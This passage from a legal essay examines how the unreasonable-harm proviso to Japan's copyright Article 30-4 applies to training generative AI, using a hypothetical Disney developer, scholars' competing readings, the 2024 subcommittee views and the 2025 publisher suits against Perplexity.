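The Disney developer was safe under that wording. Echi points out that the old proviso did not apply, even if the model was meant to compete with the films, because an ordinary film is not a database made for analysis.

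The 2018 reform replaced the reference to databases with the general wording about unreasonable harm. Kakinuma quotes the answer that Tsukasa Nakaoka, deputy commissioner of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, gave in the Diet that the new proviso would still cover such databases. Nakaoka began with a general test, saying the courts would decide by asking whether the use conflicts with the market for the work or obstructs a potential future market.

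Nakaoka thought databases met the test because works arranged for analysis have their own market. He said the thinking behind the old proviso would stay basically the same under article 30-4.

Both sides can cite his answer. The general test seems to cover a model whose films would compete with Disney's, but the example and the assurance that little would change suggest that the proviso still concerns mainly databases. Kakinuma's conclusion about the Disney developer is unconfirmed and cannot be inferred from this history.

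### The answer on STORIA's website

An article on his firm's website, STORIA's *Automatic Content Generation AI and Copyright*, does answer the question. It treats Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as a hot topic, so it dates from 2022 or later. The writer discusses the same case, cites the same page of Echi's paper and mentions giving frequent presentations on AI. All this fits Kakinuma, but the text names no author and his partner Sugiura also advises AI vendors, so it is safer to treat the article as the view of someone at the firm.

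The STORIA article argues that the proviso to Article 30-4 does not apply. If a possible effect on future sales were enough, the proviso would apply whenever a model might generate something similar to an existing work. No developer can rule this out, so all AI development would infringe copyright and Article 30-4 would lose most of its purpose. The article also questions whether analysing Disney's films damages the market for watching them. On this view, a developer may train a model on a single artist's pictures to imitate that artist's style, but anyone who then generates a close copy of an existing work infringes copyright.

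The argument about proof works only against a very loose version of the test. Echi was discussing a model built to make competing films, and a court could apply the proviso to such models without applying it to general-purpose ones. The point about the viewing market is stronger, but it covers only the act of analysis, and Disney would be complaining about the films that come afterwards.

The proviso matters all the more to artists because, in the same writer's view, they have few other ways to refuse training on their work. The article mentions mimic, a service that learned an illustrator's style from the illustrator's pictures and shut down soon after launch because of a backlash. STORIA's writer calls a posted notice forbidding such training legally meaningless, because a one-sided statement does not create a contract. Even a term that the user has accepted may be invalid if it conflicts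 with article 30-4. If someone bound by a valid term passes the picture to somebody else, the recipient may still train on it.

### Echi's argument for a wider proviso

Echi begins with the phrase about unreasonable harm, which also appears in Article 35, on copying in schools. A leading commentary interprets the phrase in Article 35 according to whether the use would obstruct potential future sales of the work. Nakaoka drew the same parallel in the Diet. The Disney developer feeds in the films to make others that could compete with them, so Echi tentatively suggests that the developer may be obstructing such sales.

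He also explains why a copyright owner might want a remedy at the training stage. Disney can sue over a generated film that copies its protected expression, but by then the film may already be in circulation. A film that borrows only Disney's style, which copyright law treats as an unprotected idea, could take Disney's audience without giving Disney any claim.

Echi takes the narrower reading seriously. Tatsuhiro Ueno had defended a version of it by citing a May 2018 resolution in which an upper house committee asked the government to make clear that uses permitted under the old law would remain permitted. The old law already allowed recording and adapting works, so Ueno argued that the proviso still covers only databases for those uses, though it may cover more when a developer distributes works to others. The Disney developer would therefore be safe, because it only records and adapts works.

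Echi doubts that a court would adopt such a complicated scheme based only on the legislature's purpose. A simpler alternative would limit the proviso to databases in every case of data analysis. That would fit the reform's aim of giving developers more freedom, but Echi finds it hard to reconcile with the text, which does not mention databases. So he sees a real chance that the reform widened the exception and also, perhaps by accident, gave owners broader grounds to object. He returned to article 30-4 in a 2024 book chapter, which he cites in *AIによるコンテンツ生成と依拠性*, so the 2020 paper may not be his final view.

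His reading is hard to reconcile with how copyright treats style. Disney could not stop a studio from having its animators study every Disney film and make a new one in the same style. If the proviso counts the audience Disney loses to an imitator, a rule about training data gives Disney protection that it doesn't have against finished films. Echi could reply that the law may attach conditions to copying, which the developer does and the animators need not do. But that doesn't explain why losing viewers to a lawful competitor is *unreasonable* harm.

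The cost of asking permission is a better argument on his side. Kurita warns that developers who collect material from the web could face prohibitive costs if they had to identify every owner and obtain consent. He also thinks the power to refuse a use and negotiate a price is an important protection for creators' economic independence. The Disney developer has only one owner to ask, so the cost argument is weak in this case.

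### The subcommittee's paper of March 2024

A copyright subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the government, took up these questions in 2023. In *文化審議会著作権分科会法制度小委員会における議論の状況について* (2023), the Agency for Cultural Affairs listed the open points, including whether the proviso covers anything besides databases for analysis, and whether it applies to developers who get round technical barriers against copying or train on pirated works.

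On 15 March 2024, the subcommittee published its views in *AIと著作権に関する考え方について*. They do not bind the courts, and the subcommittee expected to revise them as judgments accumulated and the technology changed.

The subcommittee's reading of the proviso was close to Nakaoka's example. According to the summary *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, developers may not make training copies that conflict with the present or future market for a database arranged for analysis, including one the owner supplies online. Knowingly training on pirated works makes the developer more likely to be liable if the model later produces infringing material.

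The subcommittee dealt with imitation mainly through the enjoyment condition. Like Kurita, it held that a developer loses the exception if it has an enjoyment purpose alongside the analysis, for instance if it further trains a model to output the creative expression of the training works. In its copyright teaching material, AXIES, an association that promotes information technology in Japanese universities, gives the examples of intentional overtraining and of training on a particular creator's works to generate that creator's expression. Ueno, in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, likewise describes the intention to reproduce expression as the main case in which the exception does not apply.

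The subcommittee regarded style as an idea, so output that merely shares a creator's style does not infringe. However, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), the subcommittee accepted that a developer who trains a model to imitate a specific creator's style may still have an enjoyment purpose. One creator's works can share creative expression as well as a style, and someone who trains only on those works may want to reproduce both.

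On this reasoning, the Disney developer needs permission if the model is meant to draw Disney's own characters, which are expression, but not if the developer only wants the pace and mood of a fairy-tale musical, which are style. The practical objection is that the developer has to guess, before training begins, what purpose a court would find and which recurring features of the films it would count as expression.

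Some also object that such training is still data analysis and so falls within the wording of the exception, a view the law firm Oh-Ebashi reports in *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works in the Development and Learning Phases of Generative AI*. Supporters of this view would still stop specialised models, but through the proviso. The result may be the same for the Disney developer, but Disney would have to show harm to a market instead of an intention to reproduce its expression. That might let Disney stop a model that copies only style.

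### Matsushita's argument for a broad exception

Gai Matsushita, who served with Kakinuma on METI's AI team, takes a position more favourable to developers than any of these writers. Matsushita (2025), in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について*, argues that machine learning has no purpose of enjoyment because nobody perceives the works during the process. He considers this true even when the developer wants the model to output expression, as long as the training meets the statutory definition of data analysis.

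Matsushita would also limit the proviso to harm in markets for uses other than enjoyment. A company that sells film data for analysis could rely on the proviso. Disney's cinema and streaming audiences pay to enjoy the films, so losing some of those viewers would not directly count as harm, and the developer could go ahead.

This neatly explains why databases came under the proviso. But Nakaoka's general test referred to the market for the work, without Matsushita's restriction. The claim about perception has a more serious problem, because under Article 30-4 it also matters whether the developer aims to let *other people* enjoy the expression. A developer who trains a model to recreate film scenes for an audience arguably has that aim, even if nobody watches a film during the training.

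Finally, Matsushita argues that owners lose nothing, because they can take action when a model produces something too similar to their work. He is right that they would have a strong case over close copies. Echi thinks a court could readily infer that such output came from the training films. Echi would also normally hold the model's maker responsible for generating the copy, since the maker chose the films. In the Japan chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama describes a more cautious approach, in which developers and service providers are more likely to be liable if the model often generates infringing material, or if they knew it probably would and did nothing to prevent it.

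A later lawsuit still cannot undo the spread of a film, and it gives Disney no remedy against a film that copies only its style. Much of the disagreement is about whether Disney should have any protection against that kind of copying, which the wording of the proviso does not settle.

### The law in late 2026

In September 2026, Chambers still described the meaning of the proviso as partly unsettled. News publishers have pressed the issue hardest. According to Yabe's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* (2024), they had raised severe concerns about article 30-4 before the subcommittee published its paper. Satoshi Narihara's *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* (2025) lists among the remaining legal problems how the media should share in the benefits when AI is trained on their articles.

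In August 2025 newspaper publishers began suing Perplexity, an American company whose AI search service answers questions using web pages. The Yomiuri Shimbun group brought one suit, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei jointly brought another. The publishers are asking the Tokyo District Court for injunctions and damages. They allege that the service reproduced and displayed their articles without permission, used articles behind paywalls and ignored robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated crawlers should not access. Both suits were pending at the beginning of September 2026.

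Robots.txt does not automatically affect the application of article 30-4. But Chambers explains that an owner may use such a measure to protect the market for a database built from the site's contents. A developer who bypasses it in that case may lose the exception under the proviso. This gives a technical barrier more legal weight than STORIA's writer gave an illustrator's notice.

The lawsuits could produce the first judgment on the proviso in a case about generative AI. If the publishers prove copying, Perplexity can argue that its purpose was not enjoyment, and the publishers can answer that the use harms them unreasonably. The judgment may still not help the Disney developer much. Perplexity looks up articles to answer users' questions, so the court could decide the case on what users see, without ruling on training.

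The publishers might also win outside copyright law. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court denied copyright protection to the Yomiuri's online headlines but awarded damages against a company that repeatedly copied them for profit. The headlines had taken considerable labour and expense to produce, and the court treated the copying as a tort. But it refused an injunction, so a court that took the same approach today could let an AI service keep running.

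The government has preferred voluntary rules. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains nothing on intellectual property. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office published a code of principles on generative AI, under which companies that accept it disclose information about their training data and crawlers or explain why they do not. A copyright owner preparing a lawsuit may ask whether a company trained on particular works. This is useful because Japan lacks American-style discovery, which requires the parties to hand over evidence on a large scale. Disney could use the code to learn about the copying, but would still have to argue about the proviso.

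There is little sign of an amendment to article 30-4. The agendas of the Agency for Cultural Affairs' copyright policy subcommittee for 27 August and 9 November 2026 included hearings on piracy but no separate item on AI training. AI may still come up, since the August agenda also included choosing topics for the term.

Licensing could change the argument even if the statute stays the same. Chambers reports few known licences for AI training in Japan and no established market practice, although the agency and METI have set up a forum where owners and developers can discuss them. If such licences became common, owners could say that free training conflicts with an existing market, as Nakaoka's test requires. This argument is partly circular, because developers have less reason to pay for a licence while they believe that article 30-4 lets them train for free.
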